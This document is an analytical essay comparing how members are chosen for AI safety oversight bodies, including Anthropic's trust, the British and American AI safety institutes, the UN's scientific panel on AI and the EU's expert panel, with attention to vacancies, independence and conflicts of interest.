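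Anthropic's statements suggest what it hoped to gain from the latest two appointments. When Anthropic (2026) announced Bernanke's, Daniela Amodei said his judgment would help the company anticipate AI's effects on workforces and economies. Kahn reported that she praised Stubbs's habit of following evidence "even when it went against the prevailing wisdom of the field", which she linked to AI's growing role in science. Stubbs also belongs to JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government on defense. AI's effects on the economy and science are serious subjects, but neither man's career has been about whether a model might deceive its developers or escape their control. The trustees may have wanted people whom investors and politicians would respect as the listing approached, though nobody involved has said so.

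Places on the trust have also stayed empty for a long time. At least one of the five was vacant from December 2023 to January 2026, and the trust had at most three members between April 2024 and June 2025. One place was vacant when Anthropic filed its final prospectus in November 2026. Co-option is supposed to be quick, since a few people can agree on a choice by phone. The trustees may have searched carefully, or strong candidates may have refused, but the vacancies left few trustees to take part in some important votes.

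### From trustee to executive

Cuéllar spent about seven months on the trust, whose purpose is to hold Anthropic to its mission, before leaving to become the company's first chief global affairs officer. During those months, the trust elected two directors to Anthropic's board, which oversees the management team he then joined. The trust also appointed Bernanke, who now helps choose that board.

No public evidence suggests that Cuéllar favored management while he was a trustee, and his experience in law and international affairs suits the new job. But his move shows other trustees that the company might hire them too. Anthropic calls them independent because they own none of its shares, yet a trustee who hopes for a senior job there has a financial reason to stay on good terms with its executives. Anthropic and Cuéllar must have discussed the post before August, but it isn't public when those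 talks began or whether he stood aside from the trust's work in the meantime.

A ban on working for Anthropic for two years after leaving the trust would have prevented this. It would also put off some candidates, particularly mid-career people who know the industry and expect to work in it again. The ban would probably still be worthwhile, because trustees help choose the company's board.

### The directors the trust has elected

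The trust elected its first director, Jay Kreps, a co-founder of the data company Confluent, in May 2024, although Anthropic had planned that election for 2023. The trust elected Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, in May 2025. At both elections it had at most three members and no alignment specialist, though Christiano may have taken part in the search that led to Kreps.

Chris Liddell, a former chief financial officer of Microsoft and General Motors and an official in Donald Trump's first White House, joined Anthropic's board in February 2026. Anthropic didn't say in its announcement who had elected him, but loops inferred by elimination that the trust had. Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined in April, which gave the directors elected by the trust a majority.

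That majority lasted about a month. Kreps resigned in May, presumably because of a conflict of interest, according to loops. His seat was still empty in late October, when 凤凰网 listed the board's members. The trustees could have restored their majority at any time by electing someone. Either they didn't think their directors were likely to need to outvote management, or they couldn't find a person they wanted.

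### Protecting the mission

Anthropic's case for the trust begins with the harm a dangerous AI model could do to millions of people who never bought anything from the company and so had no chance to bargain over the risk. In an ordinary company, only stockholders can elect, remove or sue directors, which pushes directors to put stockholders' financial interests first. Anthropic wanted to give some of that power to people who gain nothing when the share price rises. If those people also choose their successors, they can pick people who share their commitment to the mission, and a hostile investor can't replace them by buying shares.

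This is a good argument for taking board seats away from stockholders, but a weaker one for co-option. A regulator, a group of universities or a lottery could also choose trustees who own no shares. Co-option adds continuity, but that is valuable only if the first members were the right people, and Anthropic's own board chose them. The continuity isn't guaranteed either, because trustees can choose successors with quite different priorities. Over three years, the trust has replaced nearly everyone the company originally picked for their understanding of AI's risks.

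The listing partly tested the protection from investors. By Zinner's count, Anthropic sold about $107 billion of stock to the public and to private buyers, excluding the underwriters' extra shares, without giving the buyers any say over who becomes a trustee. But the founders' 50.1% vote would have stopped new investors from taking over the board anyway. As long as the founders keep that share, the trust matters more as a check on them than as a defense against investors. Co-option is less reassuring as a check on the founders, because their side hears about new trustees in advance and can contest the designated director.

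### Whether the trustees know enough to choose well

Trustees advise Anthropic's leaders on major decisions, so they should know what its board lacks better than an outside electorate would. Narasimhan's election is some evidence of this. Anthropic noted when he joined that he had overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines. Drug companies must show regulators that a product is safe before selling it, and AI companies would benefit from more of that discipline. He and Liddell now sit on the board's safety and risk committee.

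But none of the four people the trust has elected specializes in AI safety. The directors who have worked on AI safety are Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela, who run the company. If an independent director doubts that a model is safe to release, the best-informed board members are the executives who want to release it. Toner and McCauley had a similar problem at OpenAI.

A defender of the trust could reply that choosing directors mostly takes good judgment of people, and that directors can hire experts. I think this reply has some merit, because trustees don't vote on individual models. But advisers have no vote, and a director with no background in the subject may not know what to ask them. One alignment specialist among the five trustees would help the others distinguish candidates who understand the danger from those who only talk about it well.

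Such people are hard to find. Most of them have worked for Anthropic or a competitor, or depend on funding from people close to one of the companies. Others have jobs that conflict with the seat, as Matheny's and Christiano's departures showed. The shortage explains part of the gap, but two and a half years is still a long time.

### Similar people and familiar names

Critics of co-option expect members to choose successors like themselves, because people tend to prefer others who are similar and because members mostly know people in their own field. In 2024, when three of the original five trustees were left, effective altruists had enough seats to keep control of the trust if they had wanted to, but it appointed people from other professions: a national security expert, a former judge, an economist and a physicist.

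The four newer trustees do resemble each other in other ways. All had held senior positions in prominent American institutions, and they are the kind of people who already sit on boards. Two of them overlapped at Harvard, where Stubbs was dean of science from 2018 to 2024 and Cuéllar has belonged to the Harvard Corporation, the university's highest governing body, since 2019, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026). Cuéllar left the trust two months before Stubbs was appointed, and there is no evidence that he recommended Stubbs. But a search well beyond such circles would probably have found at least one person with less conventional credentials.

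Stubbs could also have come to the trustees' attention through Anthropic. As an adviser to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, he helped its members get access to AI models, including Claude. He left that role less than three weeks before his appointment, and his successor had just spent a year on leave working with Anthropic. This doesn't prove that the company suggested him either, since anyone arranging AI for a large university would have dealt with the main suppliers. But it shows how a company can become a source of names without anyone intending it. Trustees with no search staff would naturally ask Anthropic who had impressed it, and the answers would mostly be people Anthropic got along with.

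Consulting Anthropic is useful because the company may know of a conflict of interest that the trustees have missed, and because a trustee whom management refuses to talk to would learn very little. To let the company comment on candidates without supplying them, the trustees could finish their longlist before consulting anyone at Anthropic and draw at least half of it from an outside search.

### An older case: Ben & Jerry's

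The trust's lawyers compared its way of choosing new trustees to that of a hospital board. Many hospital boards do choose their own members, but a charitable hospital has no shareholders who stand to gain if its mission changes. The ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's is a closer match. When the consumer goods company Unilever bought it in 2000, the sale agreement made an independent board responsible for the brand's social mission and let the independent members choose their successors.

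The hardest test came in July 2021, when Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied territories. Unilever got around the decision in 2022 by selling the Israeli business to its local licensee, which continued sales there. The independent board sued, a federal judge declined to block the deal, and the two sides settled. Relations stayed bad, and in December 2025 the brand's new owner, the Magnum Ice Cream Company, introduced a nine-year term limit that made the board's chair ineligible.

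Co-option did produce continuity here. More than twenty years after the takeover, the board was still willing to fight a far larger owner over what it saw as the company's mission. But it lacked the power to win, because Unilever controlled the business. Jesse Fried, a law professor who has co-written a paper on the case, told Fortune (2026) that anyone designing such a body should "imagine successors who are not as congenial" as the people in place at the start.

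Anthropic's trustees have more power than the Ben & Jerry's board had, because they can elect and remove directors who control the whole company. But employees can take control of the designated seat away from them, and the failsafe could let stockholders rewrite the rules much as Magnum did. The trustees have never publicly opposed Anthropic or removed one of its directors, so how they would behave in a serious dispute is unknown.

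## Appointment by ministers and officials: the AI safety institutes

A minister can appoint the head of a state AI safety institute directly, without an open competition. The two attractions of this method are speed and accountability. The minister answers to a parliament or a president and can face consequences for a bad choice, whereas Anthropic's trustees answer to no electorate when they choose a colleague.

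Ministers fill many British public posts through a regulated competition. The department publishes the job description, pay and length of term, and anyone may apply. A panel with an independent member reads the applications, interviews a shortlist and tells the minister which candidates could do the job. The minister makes the choice, but must publicly justify any decision to ignore the panel or skip the competition. The process usually takes months.

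Competition and direct appointment differ most in how people get onto the longlist. A stranger can get onto it by applying in a competition, but in a direct appointment somebody in or near the government has to think of the person first. Direct appointment therefore relies on referral, much as OpenAI's early board did.

### An investor takes charge in Britain

In April 2023 the British government committed £100 million to a Foundation Model Taskforce to study the safety of the general-purpose AI systems behind chatbots. In June the government named Ian Hogarth as chair. He had founded the concert-listings start-up Songkick and the venture capital firm Plural, and had co-written an annual report on the state of AI since 2018. That spring he had published an essay in the *Financial Times* urging companies to slow the race towards "God-like AI". The UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth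 to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* said that he would report directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary, but mentioned no advertisement, shortlist or interview panel.

The model was the Vaccine Taskforce of 2020, which is probably the best precedent for direct appointment. Boris Johnson asked Kate Bingham, a venture capitalist who specialised in medicines, to lead it that May, and Britain began vaccinating in December. Bingham was married to a Treasury minister, and critics objected to how she got the job. Nobody can know whether a competition would have found someone as good, but it would have taken up much of the seven months before vaccinations began. Hogarth had a deadline too, because Britain was to host the first global summit on AI safety before the end of 2023.

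His investments were the obvious difficulty with his appointment. Tech Monitor reported that, by his own account, he had invested in more than 50 AI start-ups through Plural. When ministers announced his appointment, they said he would sell his personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or safety tools for those models, but they didn't name the companies.

A later official register, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*, lists four of his investments as directly within the taskforce's scope: Anthropic, Conjecture, Lakera and Stability AI. He sold his shares in the first three. He kept the Stability AI holding but arranged to receive no personal gain from it. He also sold his stake in Faculty, an AI company that officials had judged out of scope.

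Hogarth sold his Anthropic shares for what they were worth when he became chair in June 2023, regardless of their value on the day of the sale, so he could not profit from any rise in the company's value while his staff were testing its models.

Hogarth also agreed to stay out of purchasing decisions involving companies in which he had a financial interest, and to keep the institute's confidential information from his other businesses. He remained a general partner at Plural, but recuses himself from its decisions to buy or sell stakes in companies within the institute's scope. The rule on his own economic interests exempts his passive, minority investments in funds. These terms cover his financial interests thoroughly, but they can't do much about friendships or the outlook of someone who has spent years backing AI founders and expects to continue.

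Even so, the government chose Hogarth partly because of his ties. It praised his "connections across the AI sector", and companies had promised the taskforce early access to their models, though no law required it. A chair they already knew might find it easier to get them to keep those promises.

### Britain advertises for a director

The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, which was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Hogarth stayed on as chair when Labour replaced the Conservatives in 2024. His last term listed in the register ran to December 2025, but the institute still listed him as chair in June 2026, so ministers must have extended it.

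A director runs the institute day to day. Its founding director, Oliver Ilott, moved to a more senior post in the department that housed it. Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, replaced him as interim director, as Transformer reported in *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*.

In 2026 the AI Security Institute advertised for a director on a public recruitment site. The advertisement, *Director AISI*, offered between £100,000 and £162,500 a year, which is good pay for a British official but far below what a senior researcher can earn at a leading AI company. An open advertisement can reach people no minister has met, but at that salary it mostly attracts people who are already wealthy, in public service or unusually committed to the work.

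In August the institute announced Henry de Zoete as its new director. He had founded a start-up that helped households switch energy supplier, and had long advised the government on technology. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) credits him with a key role in setting the institute up. The new chief strategy officer, Nate Burnikell, came from the institute's former parent department.

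It isn't public whether de Zoete applied through the advertisement. If he did, he may have been the strongest applicant, since few people know the institute better. But even an advertised competition isn't open if everyone involved expects a particular person to win.

The people just below the director have most of the technical knowledge. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, led a governance team at OpenAI and also advises the prime minister on AI. Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, and Chris Summerfield, the research director, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. An institute with these people on its staff can manage with a director whose main skill is getting things done in government.

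### Washington's first choices

The US Commerce Department created its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. Three months later, the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, chose Elizabeth Kelly as its first director and Elham Tabassi, NIST's chief AI adviser, as its first chief technology officer (NIST, *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*).

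Kelly came from the White House, where she had worked on financial regulation and technology policy. A senior White House official called her a "driving force" behind President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI (The Washington Times, 2024). She wasn't an AI researcher, but she knew what the president's staff wanted, and Tabassi knew the agency. During Kelly's year in charge, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the institute test their models before release (Insurance Journal, 2025). Both companies were free to refuse, so negotiating skill mattered a good deal.

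Raimondo's next choice, Paul Christiano, met opposition inside NIST. In March 2024, the month before he got the job, the technology site VentureBeat reported that some staff were threatening to resign over his expected appointment. They feared that his association with effective altruism would damage the agency's reputation for objectivity, and complained that the department had rushed his hiring. VentureBeat relied on anonymous sources, so its report is weak evidence of how many people objected.

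The staff had separate complaints about effective altruism and about the haste of the appointment. A competition might well have picked Christiano too, given his record in alignment research. It would not have changed anyone's opinion of effective altruism, but it would have answered the complaint about haste and given him the backing of a panel as well as the secretary's.

### After the change of president

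Donald Trump took office in January 2025, and Kelly left on 5 February. The table shows who has led the American institute since it opened.

| Period | Head | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 to February 2025 | Elizabeth Kelly | Left soon after the change of president |
| February 2025 to April 2026 | Apparently no permanent director | The institute got a new name and remit |
| April 2026 | Collin Burns | The Commerce Department dropped him within days |
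| April to July 2026 | Chris Fall | Resigned after three months |
| From July 2026 | Arvind Raman (acting) | Still acting director in November |

NIST also had no permanent director when Kelly left (Fortune, 2025). The Senate must approve the director, and an acting director could serve for only 210 days, according to Axios (2025). Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, became director on 30 June 2026, about eighteen months after his predecessor left.

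In June 2025 the new commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that governments had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". The centre is now called CAISSI, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists its current duties. It still tests models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, but it also represents the US abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology. Lutnick's department therefore changed the job as well as the person holding it, and someone well suited to Kelly's job might not suit this one.

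The department then chose Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic. He was the only head of the centre to have come from an AI lab. Accounts of his exit differ. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the department said it had decided to go in a different direction, and cites sources who said Burns was still completing the hiring formalities. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* reports that the administration pushed him out after four days because of his ties to Anthropic.

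Those ties were a real problem because the centre tests Anthropic's models. An independence test could have required Burns to sell any shares and recuse himself from Anthropic's evaluations, or could have ruled him out. But the department must have known where he had worked when it picked him. Anthropic was also in a dispute with the administration at the time. It had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and the defence secretary had declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain. If the reports are right, the reversal is more likely explained by politics than by a conflict of interest noticed only after a few days. A published independence test would have made it easier to tell which was the reason.

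Fall, his replacement, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term and then spent nearly four years at the research nonprofit MITRE (MeriTalk, *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI*). When he resigned in July, a Commerce Department official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the appointment had always been temporary. In April, the department had called him the centre's "next Director" without saying the appointment was temporary. It gave CyberScoop no details about why he was leaving.

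The department expected to announce a successor within weeks. In November there was still none, and Raman was running both NIST and the centre. The Senate approved his appointment to run NIST, while none of the others had or needed Senate approval. His research, though, has been on subjects such as atomic force microscopy and electronics manufacturing, according to ANSI's *Movers and Shakers* (2026).

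Control of the centre has moved towards the White House. In the spring, Lutnick invited Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology policy director, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to help manage it. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, says that three of the centre's senior officials were to move to the White House and report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official blamed the move on poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

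In June a Republican senator, Ted Budd, wrote to Kratsios and Cairncross about reports that someone had told the centre to stop publishing its test results (Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026)). The halt may not have covered everything, because NIST's website lists an assessment of a Chinese model released in mid-June. By November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, described the centre as having stopped publishing its research. Critics it quoted feared that officials might alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

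### Where officials get their names

Ministers rarely know many AI researchers, so they depend on people who do. In the US, some of those people reach government through fellowships, in which an outside organisation recruits specialists and pays them to work for a politician or agency for a year or two. Congressional offices have small budgets and can seldom match a technology company's pay, so they find it hard to turn down an expert they don't have to pay.

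In October 2023 Brendan Bordelon reported in *Politico* that one such organisation, the Horizon Institute for Public Service, was paying more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Much of its money came from Open Philanthropy, which had once held a seat on OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy's main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, had also invested in Anthropic. Critics told Bordelon that the network was steering lawmakers' attention towards speculative catastrophes and away from harms AI was already causing, and that the licensing rules it favoured would protect the leading companies from competition. Horizon and Open Philanthropy denied that the fellowship served a policy agenda.

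The critics and the funder could both be largely right. A programme can leave its fellows free to say what they like and still shape the advice Congress gets, because it chooses the fellows. If most applicants hear about it through the same few university groups, they will tend to be alike, because people associate with others like themselves. A dozen fellows are few among Congress's thousands of staff, but they were a large share of the staff who understood advanced AI in 2023.

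Think tanks are another route. Jason Matheny founded Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, served in the Biden White House from March 2021 to June 2022, and later became one of Anthropic's first trustees. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports that he used a little-known law to hire staff who later pushed for policies that Anthropic supported. He and these staff had ties to a nonprofit funded by a major investor in the company. The ties look real, but it is doubtful that he hired anyone as a favour to Anthropic, because the company had not yet released a product when he left the White House.

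The American centre also borrows specialists. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* invited experts to express interest in federal jobs or in becoming guest researchers, who work at NIST without joining its payroll. Someone on loan from an AI company can return to their old job when the loan ends, so they have a stronger tie to the company than people who have left their laboratories, such as Leung and Irving in Britain.

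As far as is publicly known, none of the institute heads in either country came through a fellowship. Ministers or their advisers already knew most of them from government, and Hogarth, who wasn't an official, had become known through his writing. Fellowships probably matter more for the staff who draw up lists and brief the minister, but those staff can also lose their jobs quickly. According to a press account quoted by Political Wire in *Trump Pushes Out AI Experts Hired by Biden* (2025), the new administration soon forced out most of the AI specialists its predecessor had hired, then looked for people with the same experience. Many of those forced out had worked on things like Social Security waiting times, which have little to do with AI safety.

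### Homeland Security's 22 advisers

In April 2024, Alejandro Mayorkas, Biden's homeland security secretary, announced the 22 members of the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board, which he chaired. It was the largest set of AI safety governance seats that one American official has filled. The board was to advise on the safe use of AI in critical infrastructure such as power grids, pipelines and airports.

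| Sector | Members | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Technology companies | 10 | The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Alphabet and Nvidia |
| Other large companies | 3 | Delta Air Lines, Occidental Petroleum, Northrop Grumman |
| Civil rights and technology nonprofits | 4 | The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights |
| Universities and think tanks | 2 | Stanford, Brookings |
| Federal, state and local government | 3 | The governor of Maryland, the mayor of Seattle |

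Thirteen of the 22 board members ran companies, and several of those companies sold the systems the board was meant to make safe. Mayorkas could reasonably argue that advice on AI in pipelines is of little use unless the people who build the AI and run the pipelines will follow it. But for that he needed their engineers more than their chief executives, who had little time to give. He also said he had deliberately left out social media companies. In an open process, someone could have challenged that decision before he announced the list.

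The board helped the department produce one substantial document, a framework published in November 2024 that divides responsibility for safe AI among cloud providers, developers, infrastructure operators, civil society and government. The board ended after nine months, in January 2025, when the Trump administration ended the memberships of all the department's advisory committees, regardless of members' conduct or views.

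### Is the speed worth it?

Direct appointment is quick when a minister wants the seat filled. Hogarth was in place two months after the government announced its funding for the taskforce, and Kelly three months after the institute's creation. Direct appointment also lets a minister leave a seat empty. Lutnick could appoint a director for CAISI without anyone's permission, yet the post apparently had no permanent holder for fourteen months, and then was vacant again from July. A competition with a published timetable would have taken longer than Raimondo took to appoint Kelly, but quite possibly less time than Lutnick took to appoint a permanent director.

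The strongest argument for letting ministers choose is democratic. Voters elected Trump, and his administration had different priorities for AI from Biden's. If Biden's appointees could have stayed for years after the election, voters would have had less say over a policy that matters to them. An institute head whom the White House ignores also won't achieve much, even if a selection panel rated them highly.

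This argument is convincing when the job is to advise on policy, but less so when it is to report test results. Whether a model helps a novice make a pathogen is a factual question, and the answer shouldn't change with an election. If the head of an institute can lose the job within days, companies and foreign governments have to wonder whether an unwelcome result would reach them, and that doubt does damage even if nobody ever interferes.

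Britain's experience suggests that a seat can have continuity without an open competition. Hogarth had no more obvious protection from a new prime minister than Kelly had from a new president, and Labour could have replaced him in 2024. It kept him, probably because both main parties wanted much the same institute. That agreement was lucky, and a minister designing a seat can't count on it. A fixed term that runs past the next election, with dismissal only for misconduct or incapacity, would give holders some protection however they were appointed. It would also make a careless choice much harder to undo, which is a good reason to pair it with a slower search.

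## Open calls and nominations: expert panels and advisory councils

Open nomination is slower, but it can reach more people because a candidate doesn't have to know a director, a trustee or a minister's adviser. The biggest trial of this method in AI is the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members provide the world's governments with assessments of AI's opportunities, risks and effects.

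### From 2,600 applicants to 40 members

The UN General Assembly, where every member state has a vote, created the panel in August 2025. In the founding resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), it told the secretary-general, António Guterres, to hold an open call with published criteria and then recommend 40 people. The Assembly would appoint them for three years.

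The United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates* ran from 25 September to 31 October. Anyone except UN staff could apply by filling in an online form and emailing a CV of up to three pages. The call asked for outstanding expertise in AI, in its applications or in related fields such as ethics and international law. It also said the work was unpaid. Unpaid work favours people whose employers will let them do it on salary, such as professors and the staff of large companies.

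More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. Forty were chosen, or about 1.5% of applicants.

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the cultural and scientific agency UNESCO, and the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies screened the applications. In *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*, Guterres called their review independent. It may have been independent of companies and governments, but all three organisations belong to the UN system and now staff the panel's secretariat. In its account of the selection, the UN doesn't name the people who read the applications or give the size of any shortlist.

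The reviewers had 96 days between the application deadline and the announcement of the 40 names on 4 February 2026. If two people had spent ten minutes each on every application, the reading alone would have taken about 870 hours, or five months of full-time work for one person. The first round of screening was probably quick, and hurried reviewers tend to rely on famous names and employers.

Guterres also had to balance the list by region and gender, consider governments' nominees, and choose no more than two people with the same nationality or affiliation. He recommended 19 women and 21 men. Eight members come from African countries, including Burkina Faso, Cabo Verde and Uganda, and one is from Saint Kitts and Nevis, which has about 50,000 people. Someone drawing up an invitation list from memory would probably have missed several of these members.

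The members' workplaces are less evenly spread across countries than their nationalities. Only two members are listed as Americans, but at least six have posts at American universities. Adji Bousso Dieng, listed under Senegal, and Aleksandra Korolova, listed under Latvia, both teach at Princeton. They may well bring different experience to the panel, but they are also colleagues, which a rule based on nationality doesn't take into account.

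The limit on affiliations has a similar gap. It stops one company from taking three seats, but it would allow twenty companies to take two each. In practice, Oweke writes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, four of the 40 members have their main jobs at big American technology companies. Oweke, who had negotiated at the UN for a bloc of developing countries, writes that nearly all governments wanted to protect the panel from the industry, but they disagreed about protecting it from governments. Developing countries wanted governments to have more say in nominating experts, and richer countries strongly opposed this.

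The Assembly voted on 12 February. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records 117 votes in favour, two against (the United States and Paraguay) and two abstentions (Tunisia and Ukraine). The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. The Inquirer reported that the US also complained of "the nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the members. The complaint about transparency was reasonable, though better screening would hardly have won over a government that didn't want the panel to exist.

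Ukraine supported the panel but objected to one member, the expert Russia nominated. Its delegate said this person had close links to Russian institutions, including a management role at a leading state-owned bank. The Assembly voted on the list as a whole, just eight days after Guterres announced it, so Ukraine could only accept or reject all 40 members together. The vote gave the panel legitimacy with governments but was almost useless as a check on individual members.

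### Disclosure to the UN, but not to the public

Every candidate had to disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that might affect their impartiality, and members must keep these disclosures up to date. But the resolution doesn't require anyone to publish them.

The panel presented its first report in July 2026. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), at Umeå University in Sweden, pointed out in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the report contained no declarations of individual members' interests. The report listed the panel's donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not how much each gave or on what conditions. The critics objected that readers were being asked to take the panel's independence on trust, though they said this wasn't evidence of capture.

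They also thought that the report's emphasis on advanced models and catastrophic risk matched the research interests of some of the panel's most prominent members. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) does warn that AI could lead to catastrophic outcomes, but it also covers jobs, human rights, child safety and the languages that AI serves badly. A panel with different members might have ranked these subjects differently, or it might have ranked them the same way because the evidence on loss of control had been growing. An outsider can't tell which without an explanation of how the panel chose its priorities.

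In September, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. If the members had declared these ties when they applied, the UN had known about them for almost a year. Publishing the declarations in February would have caused some embarrassment, but much less than a newspaper investigation.

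The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (May 2025) supported open nominations and a list compiled by the secretary-general, but advised the UN to limit the core committee to experts with no direct ties to industry or government. The UN adopted the open call without that restriction.

### The European Union's panel

The EU's AI Act also requires a panel of independent experts. The panel advises the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models, and can formally alert it to a dangerous model. A majority of members must support an alert, so it matters who is on the panel.

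*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) allows a panel of up to 60 experts, who serve renewable two-year terms. At least four-fifths must be nationals of EU countries, Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway. Each of these 30 countries gets one to three members, provided it has a qualified applicant and the panel still covers the necessary expertise. If two candidates are equally qualified, the European Commission must prefer the one from the underrepresented gender.

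The European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) was much more specific than the UN's call. Applicants needed a doctorate or equivalent experience, and proven expertise in at least one of eight areas, including testing what models can do, preventing model theft, and risks such as deception and self-replication. Applications closed on 14 September 2025, and the Commission announced the panel on 1 June 2026.

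The European Commission's call for scientific panel members attracted hundreds of applicants, according to *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* (Zenner, 2025). If that means between 200 and 1,000 people, the Commission chose between 6% and 30% of them, a far larger share than the UN did. Narrow criteria probably discouraged people with little chance of selection, which left reviewers more time for each remaining applicant.

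Zenner, an adviser to a member of the European Parliament, argued against the national quotas, which member states had pressed the Commission to include. He doubted that countries as small as Malta or Cyprus would each have an expert ready to deal with the most advanced models. He wanted specialists who had tested such models, including younger researchers who would do the work, and feared another panel of generalists.

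The European Commission's list of members suggests that the quotas did less damage than he feared. All 27 EU countries have at least one member. With Iceland and Norway, their nationals hold 49 of the 60 seats, one more than the minimum. But the rule concerns nationality, and many European specialists work outside Europe. Mantas Mazeika, one of two Lithuanians, is a researcher at the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco. Hjalmar Wijk, one of three Swedes, works at METR, a Californian organisation that measures how well AI systems carry out long tasks.

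The panel also includes Marius Hobbhahn, a co-founder of Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI before joining the Alignment Research Center. The Commission found several alignment specialists with one advertisement. Anthropic's trust has none, although a seat on it is harder to fill than a two-year advisory post on a panel of 60.

Hilton's career shows which ties to AI providers the Commission allows. Members can't be employed by a provider, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence, when they apply or during their term. Former employees are eligible, but they must declare their jobs from the past five years, along with research funding, advisory roles and current investments. The Commission publishes the declarations. The form also covers the interests of a member's partner, children and parents, but not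 friends.

When the Commission was drafting these rules, the ICCL, an Irish civil liberties organisation, urged it to avoid even the appearance of a conflict of interest (*Submission to the European Commission on the establishment of the Scientific Panel*, 2024). Zenner thought that many of the best researchers inevitably have some dealings with companies, and that this is acceptable if enough other members have none and the group as a whole is impartial. His argument is stronger for a panel of 60 than for a small board, where one compromised member could decide a vote. But it works only if outsiders can count members' ties to companies, so the published declarations are very important.

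The regulation also provides a good way to fill empty seats. Qualified applicants who are not selected go onto a reserve list, and the Commission can replace a dismissed member from it without a new search. A similar list could have helped Anthropic's trustees fill their vacancies.

### Advisers nominated by governments

The International AI Safety Report reviews the science of AI risk for governments. In November 2023, as host of the first AI safety summit, the UK government appointed Yoshua Bengio to chair it directly, without an open call. Bengio is a Canadian computer scientist who had already won the Turing Award, the highest honour in his field. An interim report appeared six months later, in May 2024, and the full version followed in January 2025.

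Governments had a say through an expert advisory panel. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, 2026), 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) each nominated one adviser for the report's second edition. Governments could choose their nominees however they liked. Canada picked its chief science adviser and Brazil a computer science professor. Some were slow to nominate, and the UK government's panel list for the *International AI Safety Report* still showed Australia as "awaiting nomination" in July 2025.

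The advisers gave only technical feedback, and Bengio and the other experts who wrote the report had full control over its content. This limits the damage a badly chosen adviser can do. It also means that the important choice was who would chair and write the report, and the nominating countries had little part in that choice.

Bengio is also co-chair of the UN panel and a member of the EU's. He got his three seats through a government commission, a worldwide call and a European call. He is the most cited computer scientist in the world, so almost any fair method would put him near the top. But a government that finds all three bodies agree should remember that they aren't entirely separate groups. A limit on how many such seats one person may hold would help, though the bodies would lose some of the time of someone very well qualified.

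### What open nomination has added elsewhere

The UN's climate panel, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), has much more practice at choosing experts. Governments and observer organisations, such as universities and environmental groups, nominate scientists to write its reports. Governments also elect the bureaus of the panel's three working groups, which choose among the nominees. In August 2025, the IPCC announced that it had selected 664 experts from 111 countries for its seventh assessment, about 18% of the 3,771 nominees. Of those selected, 46% were women, up from 33% for the sixth assessment, and 51% came from developing countries or economies in transition, up from 44%.

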